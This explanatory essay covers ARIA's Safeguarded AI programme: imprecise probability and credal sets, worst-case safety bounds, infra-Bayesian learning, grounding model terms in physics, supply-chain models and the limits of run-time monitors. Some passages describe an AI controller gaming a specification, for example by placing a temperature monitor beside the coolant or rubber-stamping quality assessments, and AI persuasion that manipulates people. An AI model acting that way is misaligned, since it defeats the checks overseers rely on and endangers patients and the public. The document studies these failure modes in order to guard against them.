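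*Partiality* means that a process may produce no proper outcome. For example, a program may run forever or reject its input. A program can pick a random point in a disc by picking a random point in the smallest square that contains it and discarding the point if it lies outside the disc. The disc fills about 78.5 per cent of the square, so roughly one attempt in five produces no point. Mathematicians usually represent such cases with an extra outcome, written ⊥.

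### Sets of distributions

Most real systems involve more than one of these. A pump may break down at random, at a rate that its owners know only roughly. A modeller can describe this with a *credal set*, a convex set of probability distributions, any of which may be the right one. In its 2024 call, ARIA describes credal sets as "an elegant baseline combination" of probability and nondeterminism, both of which are special cases. A set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution. A set that contains every distribution over the legal chess moves specifies only which moves are possible.

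The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one complete set of probabilities. The set is convex if, for any two opinions on the committee, every weighted average of them is also on it. Including these averages doesn't change the extremes, because an average never lies above the higher opinion or below the lower one. Most definitions also require the set to be closed, meaning that it includes its edges, so that there is always a most pessimistic member.

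Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses two urns to show what a single distribution leaves out. Half the balls in one urn are red, and nobody knows the proportion in the other. A ticket for either urn pays 100 if a ball drawn from it is red. Nothing favours red over the other colour in the unknown urn, so a single distribution has to give red a probability of one half there too, and the two tickets are worth the same. People, however, systematically prefer the urn they know. With a credal set, a cautious buyer can value each ticket by its lowest expected payment. If the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, its ticket is worth 20, and the other is still worth 50.

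ARIA wrote in the 2024 call that probability alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility". It borrowed the computer scientist Jeannette Wing's idea of proving claims about a whole class of probabilistic models at once.

A Bayesian statistician could reply that she can put a distribution on the unknown rate as well. Suppose a component's daily probability of failure is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.03, and she treats all values in between as equally likely. She then calculates a chance of about 0.18 that it fails within ten days. If the agreed limit were 0.20, the component would pass, although its real chance of failing would exceed the limit for every daily rate above about 0.022. Her average works well for an owner of many components with unrelated rates, but it is a poor guide if they all come from one factory and share the same rate.

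The reply has some merit, because somebody still has to use judgement to choose the ends of the range in a credal set. A statistician who gave some weight to a rate of 0.05 would be better prepared for that rate than an engineer who left it out of the set.

### The safety condition

ARIA defines correctness in the 2024 call as a claim about every model in the class. In each of them, the probability of harm caused by deploying the system must stay within a "societal risk criterion", a limit that people have agreed on. Let C be the credal set that describes the world with the system in use, H the harmful outcome and δ the limit. The condition is then

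max { P(H) : P ∈ C } ≤ δ

The largest probability of harm under any distribution in the set must not exceed the limit. Statisticians call this largest value the *upper probability* of harm.

In the component example, suppose the harm is a failure within ten days and the limit on its probability is 0.30. If the daily probability of failure is *p*, the chance of a failure within ten days is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 0.096 when *p* is 0.01 and 0.263 when *p* is 0.03. The upper probability, 0.263, is below the limit, so the system passes. These bounds hold even if the daily probability changes, provided that the chance of failure on each day, for a component that has lasted until then, stays between 0.01 and 0.03.

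The upper bound can also account for partiality. Suppose the control software hangs at some point in the ten days with probability 0.02, and the model does not cover what happens next. A cautious modeller counts every such case as harm, so the upper bound becomes 0.263 + 0.02 = 0.283, which still passes.

Now suppose the component's true daily failure rate is 0.05. Its chance of failing within ten days is 0.401, well over the limit, but the system has already passed. The proof contains no mistake, but it relies on the false assumption that the rate never exceeds 0.03. If the engineers had widened the range to 0.01 to 0.06, the upper bound would have been 0.461, and the checker would have rejected the system.

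The wider range is a sound over-approximation of the component with a rate of 0.05 because it includes that rate, just as the car model included every path within the pedestrian's speed limit. The narrower range is not sound because it leaves that rate out. Soundness matters because the highest chance of harm across a set of distributions is at least as high as the chance under any one of them. So if the credal set contains the distribution that really governs the component, its upper bound on the chance of harm cannot be lower than the real chance.

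A claim can therefore be true without being exact. "The chance of failure is at most 0.461" is true of a component whose chance is 0.401 and of one whose chance is 0.183. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call a model true if the environment always behaves in one of the ways the model allows, so several models of different widths can be true at once. The table shows what happens under the two ranges when the daily rate is really 0.02 or 0.05.

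| True daily rate | True chance over ten days | Range 0.01 to 0.03 (bound 0.263, accepted) | Range 0.01 to 0.06 (bound 0.461, refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.183 | The bound is true, and the system meets the limit | The bound is true, but the checker refuses a system that meets the limit |
| 0.05 | 0.401 | The bound is false, and the checker accepts a system that breaks the limit | The bound is true, and the checker rightly refuses the system |

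Widening a range never makes a true bound false, but it can cause the checker to reject good systems, and critics doubt that bounds wide enough to be true would be useful in practice. Over-approximation also supports only claims that hold for every behaviour in the model. If only some of those behaviours lead to a good result, they may be ones that the model allows but the real system cannot produce.

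Ammann gives a different version of the condition as an example in the second thesis. It limits the probability of harm relative to what would have happened without the system, which she calls the "do-nothing counterfactual". One natural way to write this is to require that the probability of harm with the system minus the probability without it is at most δ for every possibility in the set.

Suppose an AI controller works the component harder and adds 0.005 to its daily failure rate, whatever that rate is. The upper probability of failure over ten days is then just under 0.30. The controller itself adds much less, about 0.037 if the original rate was 0.03 and 0.045 if it was 0.01. The total risk is highest if the original rate was 0.03, but the added risk is highest if it was 0.01, because the component was then more likely to survive without the controller.

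The bound has to assume the same component reliability with and without the controller. If an engineer subtracted the lowest chance without the controller from the highest chance with it, she would get 0.204, more than four times the right answer, because she would be treating the same component as reliable in one calculation and unreliable in the other. Her bound would still be true, but a strict limit on added harm would wrongly rule the controller out.

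The comparison is fairer to a system that people use in an already dangerous situation, such as treating very ill patients. It also requires a second model, of the world without the system, and somebody has to decide what doing nothing means. For an electricity grid, doing nothing would presumably mean leaving the current operators in charge.

### Unknowns that two parts of a model share

The same mistake can happen when people join models, and much of the funded work on imprecise probability aims to prevent it. Suppose a valve in a building's cooling system has jammed, and nobody knows whether it jammed open or shut. Tomorrow is equally likely to be hot or cold. A shut valve will cause damage on a hot day, and an open valve will cause damage on a cold one. The chance of damage is therefore exactly ½ whichever way the valve jammed.

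In the standard mathematics of credal sets, the chance of damage depends on the order in which the modeller writes the two facts. If the valve comes first, the chance is ½. If the weather comes first, the valve's position may depend on the weather, as if an opponent set it after seeing the weather, and the chance of damage can be anything from 0 to 1.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, trace the problem to two rules that programmers rely on. The first lets them swap independent lines of a program, and the second lets them move a step shared by both branches of an "if" to before the "if". Liell-Cock and Staton prove that any mathematical model that satisfies both rules must treat some programs with different credal sets as equal, unless it records more information. They solve this by naming every unknown. Two mentions of the same valve share a name, so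 the chance of damage is ½ in either order. Separate valves for hot and cold days have different names, so the chance of damage may be anything from 0 to 1.

They also prove that bounds calculated with names are never looser than those from the standard method, and are sometimes tighter. They further prove that the method keeps no more detail than it needs, since treating more programs as equal would require merging different credal sets or giving up one of the two rules.

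Names matter for the component too. Its rate could be one unknown that stays fixed for ten days or ten unknowns, one for each day. Either way, the chance of failing within ten days lies between 0.096 and 0.263. But the choice affects claims that compare the probabilities of events at different times, which ARIA also wants to prove. With one fixed rate, the component is never more than about 3.2 times as likely to fail within ten days as within three. If the rate can change, it could be 0.01 for three days and 0.03 for the next seven, which raises the ratio to about 7.3.

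Modellers have to decide from their knowledge of the real system whether two unknowns should share a name. When in doubt, separate names are safer, because the set they produce includes the case in which the two unknowns are the same. But separate names do not protect against every hidden link. If two pumps each fail with a daily probability of at most 0.03, and the model treats their failures as independent once the rates are fixed, then the probability in the model that both fail on the same day is at most 0.0009. If both pumps run on one unreliable power supply, the real probability could be as high as 0.03.

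*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the method into a library of about 1,200 lines of Haskell. In one example, a robot must make two moves in a row to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The library calculates that the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. It uses names to distinguish the two moves' unknown probabilities. If a programmer uses the same name for two steps, the compiler rejects the program, because it is unclear whether the second step repeats the first result or draws a new one.

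*Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) represents programs with both kinds of choice as diagrams, and gives rules for reasoning about them by replacing part of a diagram with an equivalent part. It starts from a variant of the named-unknowns model and adds conditioning, the step in which a program takes account of an observation.

Alexandra Silva's project extends Outcome Logic, a set of rules for proving what a program can and cannot do. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) contains rules for programs that are both random and nondeterministic. "Demonic" means the proof must hold however the nondeterministic choices turn out. *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (2024) covers random programs that run at the same time, where the uncertainty comes from the order in which the computer interleaves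 their steps. That paper's convex sets include an extra outcome for undefined behaviour, so they combine all three kinds of uncertainty on ARIA's list.

### Infra-Bayesian uncertainty

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should learn and act when its beliefs are sets of distributions. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. An infra-Bayesian belief contains more than a credal set. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), each member has a probability part and an *offset*, a number added to the expected result.

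The jammed valve shows why the offset is needed. If damage counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss the evening before is ½. The next morning, an agent that considers only what can still happen expects a loss of 1, because its worst case is a shut valve if the weather is hot and an open valve if it is cold. So its estimate doubles whatever the weather, and it could have predicted this the evening before.

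When an infra-Bayesian agent observes a hot day, it keeps an offset for the expected loss from the cold day that did not happen. If the valve is shut with probability *x*, the hot day contributes *x*/2 to the expected loss and the offset contributes (1 − *x*)/2. The sum is ½ for every *x*, so the observation does not change the agent's estimate or any plan based on it.

This extra record makes infra-Bayesian beliefs harder to combine. The online essay *Uncertainty in all its flavours* describes infra-Bayesianism as the smallest theory that includes possibility, probability and reward. According to the essay, an agent cannot combine its infra-Bayesian beliefs about two unrelated coin tosses into one belief about the pair, so it can hold such beliefs only about the world as a whole. This is a serious limitation for a programme that aims to build large models from small ones. Liell-Cock and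 Staton fix a similar problem for ordinary credal sets by naming the unknowns, but their method includes no offset.

ARIA funded Kosoy's team to study learning with such beliefs. Appel and Kosoy give a strong argument for using sets. An agent has far too little computing power to hold an exact model of the physical world, or even a list of candidate models that includes one, but it may still hold a partial model that is true. A self-driving car, for example, can use physics and common driving habits to predict part of what other cars do, while the rest depends on the quirks of individual drivers.

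Appel and Kosoy measure success by *regret*, the gap between what the agent earns and the best result it could have guaranteed if it had known the true partial model from the start. For environments with a finite number of states, they proved that regret can be kept from growing faster than the square root of the number of attempts. With a hundred times as many attempts, the average shortfall per attempt is therefore about ten times smaller. The best earlier bound grew faster. However, their algorithm is too slow to be practical, and they left open whether a fast one exists.

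*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives a fast algorithm with the same rate of learning for a narrower problem. In this problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome, and simple linear equations limit the average outcome of each action. The paper first presents a slower version of the algorithm that is easier to follow. In this version, the agent starts with a very narrow guess about which average outcomes are possible. It repeats one action many times, averages the results, and widens its guess if the average falls outside it. This is like widening the component's range from 0.03 to 0.06, except that the data prompt the change.

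Their result is an advance, but it gives only limited assurance of safety. Low regret allows early failures, as long as they become rare relative to the number of attempts. Such failures are more acceptable in an investment portfolio, another of Appel and Kosoy's examples, than in a reactor. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of their problem are NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP.

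### Calculating the worst case

Finding exact bounds is hard even without any learning. In the programs that Liell-Cock and Staton study, the worst case always occurs when each unknown is at one end of its range, so their exact method tries every combination of ends. Ten separate daily rates give 1,024 combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. The component is obviously most likely to fail when every rate is high, but the worst case in a large model is seldom so easy to find. Computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle.

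They offer two faster methods. One follows the slope of the probability towards its highest point, but it can stop at a lower peak. In their tests on urns with increasing numbers of colours, it stayed accurate only up to nine colours. This kind of error is dangerous in a safety proof, because a search that misses the worst case gives an upper bound that is too low.

The other method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and needs only one pass. Its bounds are sound but can be very loose, because it does not track when the same unknown appears in more than one place. For one program whose expected score is exactly 0, it gives a range from −5 to 5. In the valve example, it would give a chance of damage between 0 and 1 instead of ½, even if the modeller had named the valve correctly. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest using it to screen a model before trying the slower methods. If its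 upper bound is below the limit, the system is safe within the model and a tighter bound is unnecessary.

The library also handles only choices among a finite number of options, and Liell-Cock and Staton call continuous distributions a further challenge. Ammann likewise lists the moves from discrete to continuous states and from precise to imprecise probability among the advances the programme still has to make. A model of the liquid nitrogen tank needs both, because the tank's level can take any value and a cautious engineer would want to give the boil-off rate as a range.

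## How the programme ties a model's terms to the world

A credal set can represent the claim that a pump fails on between 1 and 3 per cent of days, but the mathematics does not connect the word "pump" to a machine. Dalrymple explained how he hoped to make such connections in *A list of core AI safety problems*, an online post from August 2023, about a year before the programme's research began. The post proposes an answer to each of thirteen problems.

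### Grounding terms in physics

One problem on the list is that a plan to end the danger from AI might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Dalrymple hoped that people could check the ontology and the specification, written in a formal language they can read, rather than the plan itself. A proof checker would then confirm that the plan meets the specification. He thought this was possible because scientific principles and requirements are generally much simpler than engineering blueprints. For example, the requirement that a bridge carry a 40-tonne lorry fits on one line, but the drawings of the bridge may fill a cabinet.

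His specification would also cover only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than everything people value. He admitted that even this is hard to write down, and thought that most of the difficulty was in connecting human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI system acts.

For that step he proposed formal *bridging relations*, statements that connect a term at one level of description with terms at a lower level. For example, the pressure of a gas is a number on a dial at the higher level, and at the lower level it comes from molecules hitting the walls. If the gas is not too dense, its pressure equals one third of its density multiplied by the average squared speed of the molecules. Nitrogen molecules at room temperature move at about 510 metres a second, so at a density of 9.2 kilograms per cubic metre the pressure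 is about 800,000 newtons per square metre, or 8 bar. An engineer can write "8 bar" in a specification, and the relation determines what must be true of the molecules.

Dalrymple wanted AI systems of roughly human ability to do much of the work of writing these relations. He chose physics as the bottom level because physical phenomena are likely to stay the same however much powerful AI changes the world, and because scientific explanations of them are compact enough for people to understand. The argument works well for pressure, since an overfilled tank would burst for the same reasons even if AI systems redesigned every factory.

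A model needs more than physical laws. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. Researchers have to infer such facts from data, and the model has to represent the remaining uncertainty.

Many terms in safety specifications also lack an agreed bridging relation. In the first thesis, Dalrymple gives "Injured" as an example of a condition that modellers could define in the same language as the dynamics. Physics can help predict which collisions break a bone, but somebody has to decide whether a bruise counts as an injury.

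A commenter on the 2023 post raised a harder case, in which AI-generated persuasion leaves everyone effectively insane. The commenter argued that people would first have to specify human values to rule this out, because otherwise nobody could check whether an argument was misleading. Dalrymple replied that people would settle such questions while drafting the specification, with help from AI no smarter than they are, and that the superintelligent system would only produce arguments that its plan met the specification.

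He also relied on leaving human behaviour largely open in the model. His scheme penalises a plan for making the world diverge from what would have happened without powerful AI. If the model predicted people's behaviour exactly, the AI system could score well by forcing them to behave as predicted. He argued that the system gains nothing by interfering with people if the model allows them to do almost anything. The commenter still could not see how to define divergence so that the system could also do its work. A model that allows every human reaction also cannot support a proof that a plan will leave people's judgement intact, so protection against manipulation would come from the system's incentives.

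### Ranking models by what connects them to the world

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if it were built successfully. The last column of the table gives what would mainly justify trusting each kind.

| Level | World model | What would connect it to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A likeness between the training data and later conditions |
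| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Its record of correct predictions |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models | Fit to data, and agreement with models scientists have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' judgement |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Experiments that support the laws, and data on starting conditions |
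| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing, as the claim assumes no facts about the world |

The ranking does not account for the chance of success, so an audited model may be a better choice than a physics-based one that nobody can finish. Dalrymple and colleagues place engineers' hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous because writing a model by hand does not prove that it follows from physics. They also suggest level 5 for a system's sensors, which is surely too high, since no sensor reads correctly in every possible world.

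At level 4, a simple model is a "sound abstraction" of a detailed one if it always allows whatever the detailed model produces. For example, a detailed model of a gas might track the position and velocity of every molecule, while a simple model tracks only the pressure. If we run the detailed model forward and then work out the pressure, the result must be one that the simple model allows when run forward from the initial pressure. Trust in the simple model then rests on the evidence for the detailed one. The specification must also keep the system within conditions where physicists know their theories to be accurate. This is easy for present-day AI systems, which seem very unlikely to depend on quantum gravity.

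When a commenter on the 2023 post doubted that formal checking could cope with so many states, Dalrymple agreed that the models would need coarse-graining, mostly learned by machines, rather than a simulation of every molecule. He accepted that tighter bounds take more computing time, but thought a computer could guarantee a sound bound in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states. If the bound was too loose to justify using the AI system, people would not release the system. Critics doubt that anyone can build accurate enough models of the systems that matter.

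A single safety case can combine models of different strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest strong models for engineered parts and weaker ones for social phenomena. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and readable, and note that such a model would amount to a general AI system. They instead propose giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them, as in the car model with the pedestrian's paths.

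### One term from the specification to the sensor

Suppose a compressor feeds gas into a vessel through an inlet valve, and the specification requires the pressure to stay below 8 bar. A sensor accurate to 0.2 bar takes a reading every two seconds. In the world model, the compressor raises the pressure by at most 0.05 bar a second, and the valve takes at most two seconds to shut.

The controller must shut the valve early enough to allow for a sensor that reads up to 0.2 bar low, a rise of up to 0.1 bar before the next reading, and a further rise of up to 0.1 bar while the valve shuts. Subtracting these from the 8 bar limit gives 7.6 bar. If the controller orders the valve shut at any reading of 7.6 bar or more, the modelled pressure stays below 8 bar, and a proof checker can confirm this. The real vessel is safe only if several other links also hold.

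| Link | What secures it |
|---|---|
| The vessel is safe below 8 bar | Measurement of its strength, and judgement about the margin |
| "Pressure" describes how the molecules behave | Proof within physics, which rests on experiment |
| The sensor and the specification count from the same zero | A person's judgement |
| The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar | Measurement, and judgement that it still works as it did when tested |
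| The pressure rises by at most 0.05 bar a second | Measurement, and judgement about what could go wrong |
| The valve shuts within two seconds | Measurement, and judgement about wear |
| Shutting the valve at 7.6 bar keeps the modelled pressure below 8 | Proof |
| The controller runs the program that the proof describes | Proof for the translation into machine code, and a person's check of what is installed |

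The zero point of a pressure scale is easy to overlook. The formula for molecules gives pressure measured from a vacuum, but many gauges measure from the pressure of the surrounding air, so they read about 1 bar lower. If the specification's 8 bar is measured from a vacuum and the sensor measures from the surrounding air, a reading of 7.6 bar means about 8.6 bar on the specification's scale. This mistake is five times the sensor's stated error, and the proof does not reveal it because both numbers are just called "pressure". In ARIA's model of a nitrogen tank, even the unit is undefined. The relief valve opens at a pressure of "8 units", and anyone applying the model to a real tank would have to decide what a unit is.

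The phrase "accurate to 0.2 bar" also needs interpretation, because the figure on a data sheet may cover only about 95 per cent of readings. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of readings, or nearly a thousand a day, are more than 0.2 bar below the true pressure. Most would be harmless, because the pressure is usually well below the limit. But the proof relies on no error exceeding 0.2 bar, so it would be unsound for this sensor. The engineers could use a wider error bound or include the probability of larger errors in the model, but only if somebody checks what the figure means.

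Some links could rely less on measurement and more on proof. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for sensors, motors and memory devices whose makers would use physics to prove that the devices meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. They cite a practical reason: attackers have hacked formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Such a sensor would be useful on the vessel, but its factory would still have to build it as designed, and a technician would have to fit it to the right vessel.

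Ammann points out that a regulator or customer who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them and not a different one. She lists this among the social problems the programme has yet to solve.

### Learning the terms from people who run supply chains

In the first thesis, Dalrymple follows the AI researcher Richard Sutton in arguing that designers cannot build the endless complexity of the world into a system by hand. The programme therefore provides only the meta-ontology, rather than one finished ontology. For each use, AI assistants and experts in the field have to choose the terms and connect them to real things.

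HASH, a London software start-up, gives one of the fullest accounts of this work. ARIA funds HASH to apply the programme's methods to supply chains, and HASH also leads the programme's work on how people and AI agents write and check models together. According to its *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025), computer scientists at Oxford joined the project, including an expert on Petri nets and one of the creators of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models.

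HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports that during 2025 the company held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies that make or distribute medicines. HASH recorded how the interviewees work and make decisions, and what they regard as unsafe. It then worked with the Oxford group and other funded teams to turn a library of supply-chain processes into mathematical models.

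The model for refrigerated medicines, for example, includes the past and predicted conditions at each stage of a journey, the possible interventions (such as another route or a pause in cold storage), the product's assumed tolerance of heat and cold, and the availability of replacement stock. The safety criteria include never delivering a product that has failed an assessment or still needs one, and never recommending an action that makes a breach of the temperature limits (typically 2 to 8 degrees) more likely.

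Physics supports the terms of some models much more firmly than those of others. For manufacturing, HASH proposes equations for heat transfer and mixing, with limits on temperature, pressure and the speed of the stirring blades. For decisions about building factories over the next five to ten years, the model contains demand forecasts, and HASH says it can offer only probability estimates under different assumptions.

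The refrigeration model uses the word "excursion", which in the industry means that the monitor packed with a shipment has reported a temperature outside the range. A computer can check this from the readings alone, but the readings don't establish whether the medicine still works. The industry sometimes throws away undamaged stock after a breach, and a monitor in a cool corner of the box could miss a warm one. HASH's model connects the readings with the condition of the product through a separate model of how the product degrades, which has to come from laboratory tests.

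The interviews also showed why documents and databases are not enough. People often keep the real rules for decisions in their heads, including how they weigh risks and when they think a rule can bend. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, says that a process that looks like ten steps may contain 50 steps and 20 branches. His colleague Ciaran Morinan adds that people use the same word for very different things, and that it could take a while for two people to discover they meant different things by "model" or "specification", both central terms in the programme.

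In ARIA's programme notebook, Vilkinsons describes how the results would apply to a delayed shipment of vaccine whose container is slowly warming. The controller could minimise waste, delay and cost, but the specification would forbid certain actions, such as taking stock from a higher-priority destination to serve a lower-priority one. A thermometer can measure the container's temperature, but someone has to decide how to rank the destinations, and a hospital near the bottom of the list might well disagree with the ranking.

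Interviews can give a model the right terms, but they are weaker evidence that its numbers are right. HASH developed its prototypes with realistic artificial data, and says it still needs companies' own data to validate a solution properly. Companies are often reluctant to share this data, and some of it is stored on individual machines. Another possible check is *process mining*, in which a program derives a Petri net from records of past events. Comparing this net with the one drawn from interviews could reveal steps that people forgot to mention, but not steps missing from both the interviews and the records.

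HASH planned to begin testing its most promising applications with large companies in 2026. Since the programme turned to cybersecurity, it has had fewer such tests to learn from. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects totalling £22 million.

### What a run-time monitor catches

Elicitation happens before a system goes into use. Once the system is running, the programme relies on monitors to detect when the world departs from the model. In the first thesis, Dalrymple wanted them to track the quantities on which a safety proof depends. If the main controller's safety proof no longer holds, a backup controller takes over. The backup performs less well but is safe in a wider range of situations. Ammann calls monitoring "defense-in-depth", meaning an extra layer of protection. She also describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together,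 so that the proof covers the switch between controllers.

If the model is right, two readings from the pressure vessel taken two seconds apart can differ by at most 0.5 bar. The compressor accounts for up to 0.1 bar of that, and the error in each reading for up to 0.2 bar. A jump of 0.6 bar therefore shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but not whether the compressor, the sensor or the wiring is at fault.

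Slower faults take longer to detect. Suppose the compressor develops a fault and raises the pressure from 6.99 bar at 0.08 bar a second instead of 0.05, while the sensor reads 0.2 bar low throughout. After 12 seconds the controller reads 7.75 bar and orders the valve shut, but the pressure passes 8 bar less than a second later. The monitor signals only after 14 seconds, when the readings have risen by 1.12 bar, more than the 1.1 the model allows. By then the valve is shut and the pressure has reached 8.11 bar.

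A better model of the sensor would let the monitor detect the fault at once. If engineers know that the sensor's error changes by no more than 0.05 bar between one reading and the next, the model allows a rise of at most 0.15 bar in two seconds, instead of 0.5 bar. The fault raises the readings by 0.16 bar in that time, so the monitor signals. But this adds another assumption, which the engineers also have to check by measurement.

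Some faults leave the readings consistent with the model. Suppose the thin pipe between the vessel and the sensor blocks, so that trapped gas holds the reading at 6 bar while the real pressure climbs to 9 bar. The model allows a steady pressure, so the monitor would not signal. It would also miss the mistake about zero, because a sensor that always reads 1 bar low still shows every change correctly.

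*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people are justified in relying on AI systems, contains a theorem that makes this limit precise. A guard decides whether to allow an action from what it can observe. Its designers supply a set of possible worlds, and the guard is sound if everything it allows is acceptable in whichever of those worlds is real. According to the theorem, the most permissive sound guard allows an action only if it is acceptable in every world in the set that would produce the guard's observation.

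For the vessel, a reading of 7.7 bar means a pressure between 7.5 and 7.9, so the guard can accept it. A reading of 7.9 means a pressure between 7.7 and 8.1, so the guard must refuse it, even though the real pressure may be 7.8. If the designers leave blocked pipes out of the set, the guard accepts the false reading of 6 bar. If they include them, every reading is compatible with a pressure of 9 bar, and the guard never accepts anything. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, enlarging the set can only reduce what the guard accepts. The engineers' best remedy is a second sensor with its own pipe. They could then leave out only the case in which both pipes block together, which is a much safer assumption.

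Probabilities are harder to monitor. If a model gives a component a failure probability of at most 0.03 a day, one failure does not contradict it. With a hundred such components failing independently, nine failures in a day would be strong evidence against the model, because under the model the chance of nine or more is at most about 0.3 per cent. Waiting for disasters is not a practical way to test a claim that one happens less than once in a million days. A monitor has to watch for failures of the assumptions behind the figure instead.

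A monitor also checks only the quantities in its model. If the vessel leaks poisonous gas into a room where people are working, the pressure may fall normally, so a monitor whose model includes only pressure could miss the danger.

### Ontology identification when people write the model

The programme partly avoids ontology identification because people write the models, or at least supervise AI agents that write them. In Arbital's example, the designers of the diamond machine cannot find diamonds inside a program whose only readable output is a predicted camera signal. The people who wrote the vessel model do not have this problem, since they created the variable for pressure and know which one it is. Similarly, one research direction in the Arbital entry would restrict the machine to hypotheses that have a readable meaning.

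Having people write the world model also avoids a problem described on Arbital. A machine unsure how to reinterpret its goals could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify "programmers" in its own changing picture of the world. In the programme, people revise the model from outside, so no machine has to identify them.

The same problem arises wherever a trained network determines what a term refers to. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. A level 4 specification has a logical formula at the top, but uninterpreted neural networks determine which physical states count as examples of a human concept. If one of these networks classifies people as "injured", the people who wrote the specification must again hope that the network's concept, which they cannot read, matches theirs.

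Perception raises the same issue. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a team can formalise the safety of a whole self-driving car even if nobody can define correct object recognition. The specification can require that the car not hit pedestrians, with no mention of the camera. But the proof then needs an assumption about how often the camera's software misses pedestrians. Engineers get that figure from test footage, so it holds only while the streets resemble the footage. This is still an improvement, because measuring an error rate is easier than interpreting a neural network.

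Writing the terms by hand also does not ensure that they fit the world. The designers of Arbital's machine, which represented only indivisible atoms, understood its ontology perfectly, but the machine failed because that ontology was wrong.

A similar problem could occur on a smaller scale in the vessel. Suppose the model includes only two causes of rising pressure, gas from the compressor and heat from outside, but the contents have begun a chemical reaction that produces gas. If the temperature is steady, the software's best remaining explanation is a leaking inlet valve. It might recommend shutting a second valve further up the pipe, and the pressure would keep rising. A cautious author could protect the vessel by setting a limit on the total rise in pressure from any cause and giving the backup controller a vent large enough for that limit. A major strength of sound over-approximation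 is that the author doesn't need to know the cause. But it helps only with dangers that the model has a term for, so a limit on pressure wouldn't address the danger if the new gas were poisonous.

Terms that fit the world today may stop fitting it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that developers should assume conditions will shift, because the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. Dalrymple's argument from the stability of physics resolves this concern for "pressure", but not for "quality assessment", a term in the rule that no batch of medicine leaves while it still needs one. At present, a qualified person typically weighs how long the batch was too warm. Suppose the company gives that job to an AI system that approves almost everything. Every delivered batch still has an assessment on record, so the rule holds and a monitor detects nothing unusual, but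 patients have lost most of the protection the rule was meant to provide.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it. If the specification defines an excursion by the monitor's reading, a controller could satisfy it by choosing packaging that puts the monitor next to the coolant. A good world model can represent the medicine's temperature separately from the reading, so the specification can refer to the medicine instead. People then have to test the assumed link between the reading and the medicine's temperature.

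The programme's best answer to changing conditions is to limit how long any set of terms has to last. In the 2023 post, Dalrymple proposed giving AI systems a shutdown timer and tasks with a fixed end, so that people could change course at regular intervals. The people who write the model could revise its terms at each review, and version control would let them keep the parts of the proof that still applied. This only works if someone notices that a term no longer fits and changes the model. The planners whom HASH interviewed had noticed that some planning figures in their software did not match real operations, and they routinely corrected its results by hand.

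## The critics' case: an accurate model is out of reach, and a cautious one is useless

All these ways of tying a model to the world assume people can write a model that is both true and precise enough to be useful. Critics doubt this, at least for the dangers that worry people most. They think science is nowhere near a model that could predict the effects of a powerful AI system, and that a model cautious enough to be true would rule out nearly everything useful.

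Few of the critics were writing about ARIA's programme itself. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) criticises the general scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues and a more sweeping 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a short talk by Hatfield-Dodds (2024), also addresses both papers. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Ammann answered both critics in an online post in early 2025, and Hatfield-Dodds replied in a comment.

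The criticism closest to the programme comes from readers of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Gabin Kolly's 2023 explanation of the plan that Dalrymple later took to ARIA.

### Bodies, computers and factories

Dickson begins with a successful use of verification at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers applied a tool called PropCheck to the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain design errors, but it did not show whether the rover would land safely. According to the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming errors account for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40.

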